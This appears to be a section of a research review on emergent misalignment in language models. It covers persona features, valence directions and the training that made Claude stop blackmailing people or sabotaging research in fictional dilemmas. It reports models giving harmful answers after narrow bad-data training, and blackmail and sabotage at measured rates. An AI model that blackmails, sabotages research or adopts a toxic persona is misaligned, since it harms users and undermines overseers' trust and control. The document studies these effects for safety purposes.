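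Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features before and after training, then steered with the 1,000 whose activation had risen most on the test questions. One of the features that best controlled misalignment represents a persona they call "toxic", and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) likewise found that misalignment training in four open-weight models strengthened features related to deception and jailbreak personas and weakened ones related to the assistant's identity.

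Nadaf looked for such a persona before any misalignment training. He gave a model the same answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. For each of four subjects, he used the differences in activations to define a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001.

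Removing the shared part from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Adding the shared part to the untrained model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so this intervention does not separate the broad lesson from the narrow one. The random subspace may also have contained much less of the activations, as in the experiments that removed sentiment.

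These results fit a change of character, but they do not rule out a change of value. A reckless speaker is worse than a careful one, so the subspace may contain general valence. Nadaf showed that the subspace lies mostly outside comparable subspaces for style and topic, but did not compare it with a valence direction. Cho and colleagues propose that misalignment training changes or reverses one or more value axes, and that the effect spreads because different kinds of value were already entangled. They leave testing this idea to future work.

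The new character is also sometimes inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, it chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it always chose the aligned one, although it often gave harmful answers. If the training had simply switched the model from assistant to villain, all six kinds of data would have led to the same choice.

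A third explanation is that narrow training erodes the model's earlier alignment training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that safe behaviour on many subjects depends on shared directions, which training on one subject can suppress or reverse. Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. That version could still have lost other habits of a helpful assistant.

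### Changes that stay local

Good behaviour does not always generalise so easily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

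They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, which had about 85 million. On a separate automated audit covering many other situations, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%.

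Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment even though the stories were not about blackmail. A shared evaluation of conduct could explain why lessons from advice and stories carry over to the model's own actions. A change in character could also explain it, since both kinds of data portray a thoughtful AI.

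The poor transfer from test-like dilemmas does not show that the model's values are inseparable from topics, because the model may have learned to behave well only when a prompt resembles the training data. Two other results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this resemblance matters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Safety training also improved behaviour in the dilemmas faster when some training prompts had more varied instructions and included descriptions of tools that the model did not need.

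The form of the data can also determine whether bad behavior learned in training spreads to other subjects. Vetter and colleagues identified web documents about villains and domination that activated the features behind misalignment. Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did. Perhaps the model treats a document about a villain as information about the world, and a villainous answer as information about how the assistant behaves.

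Even if a model represents value separately from topics, using a shared valence number, it must still learn which things are good, and training can change this for one thing at a time. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to favour cheese and to favour American options. After further reward training on harmless prompts that did not oppose either preference, the models still favoured cheese 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but favoured American options as little as 18.8% of the time. Both preferences could still use the same valence direction, with only the link between America and that direction becoming weaker.

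### Measuring activations before and after training

Researchers therefore can't distinguish these explanations from behaviour alone. A better test would give the model the same texts before and after training, on topics absent from the training data. Before training, researchers would find a valence direction using matched descriptions of good and bad events, and a persona direction using identical text attributed to different speakers. They would also use the prompt to hold the model's persona constant, because preference scores depend on it.

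If training changed the model's values, the scores of theft and charity along the valence direction should change even when the prompt fixes the persona. If it changed only the default character, those scores should stay about the same, and restoring the original persona component should restore the model's original behaviour. When the effect of training seems local, researchers could present the same dilemma with and without a cue from the training data, such as a list of tools. If the valence scores changed only when the cue was present, what the model learned would depend on context.

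Such a test needs both the original probe and one refitted after the model is trained further, since that training can rotate a direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between truth directions in a Llama model before and after misalignment training.

Their study comes closest to the proposed measurement, but it measured truth rather than goodness. They scored false statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In the emergently misaligned Llama model, statements denying historical atrocities or endorsing their perpetrators moved 0.28 towards true. Neutral and positive statements moved much less, so training had not made all statements seem equally truer. When the researchers instead trained the model to play historical figures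 such as Darwin, false claims those figures would have believed moved only 0.05.

This suggests that emergent misalignment goes deeper than ordinary role-play, although the comparison used different statements for the two kinds of training. A change of character could still explain the result, because more intensive training to be a historical figure moved the scores by 0.124. Wang and colleagues measured personas, as did Nadaf, and Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth, but none of them tracked both a valence direction and a persona direction on the same texts before and after training. Gilg and colleagues tested whether their preference probe still predicted the choices of character-trained models, but not whether training on one subject had changed how the model valued another.
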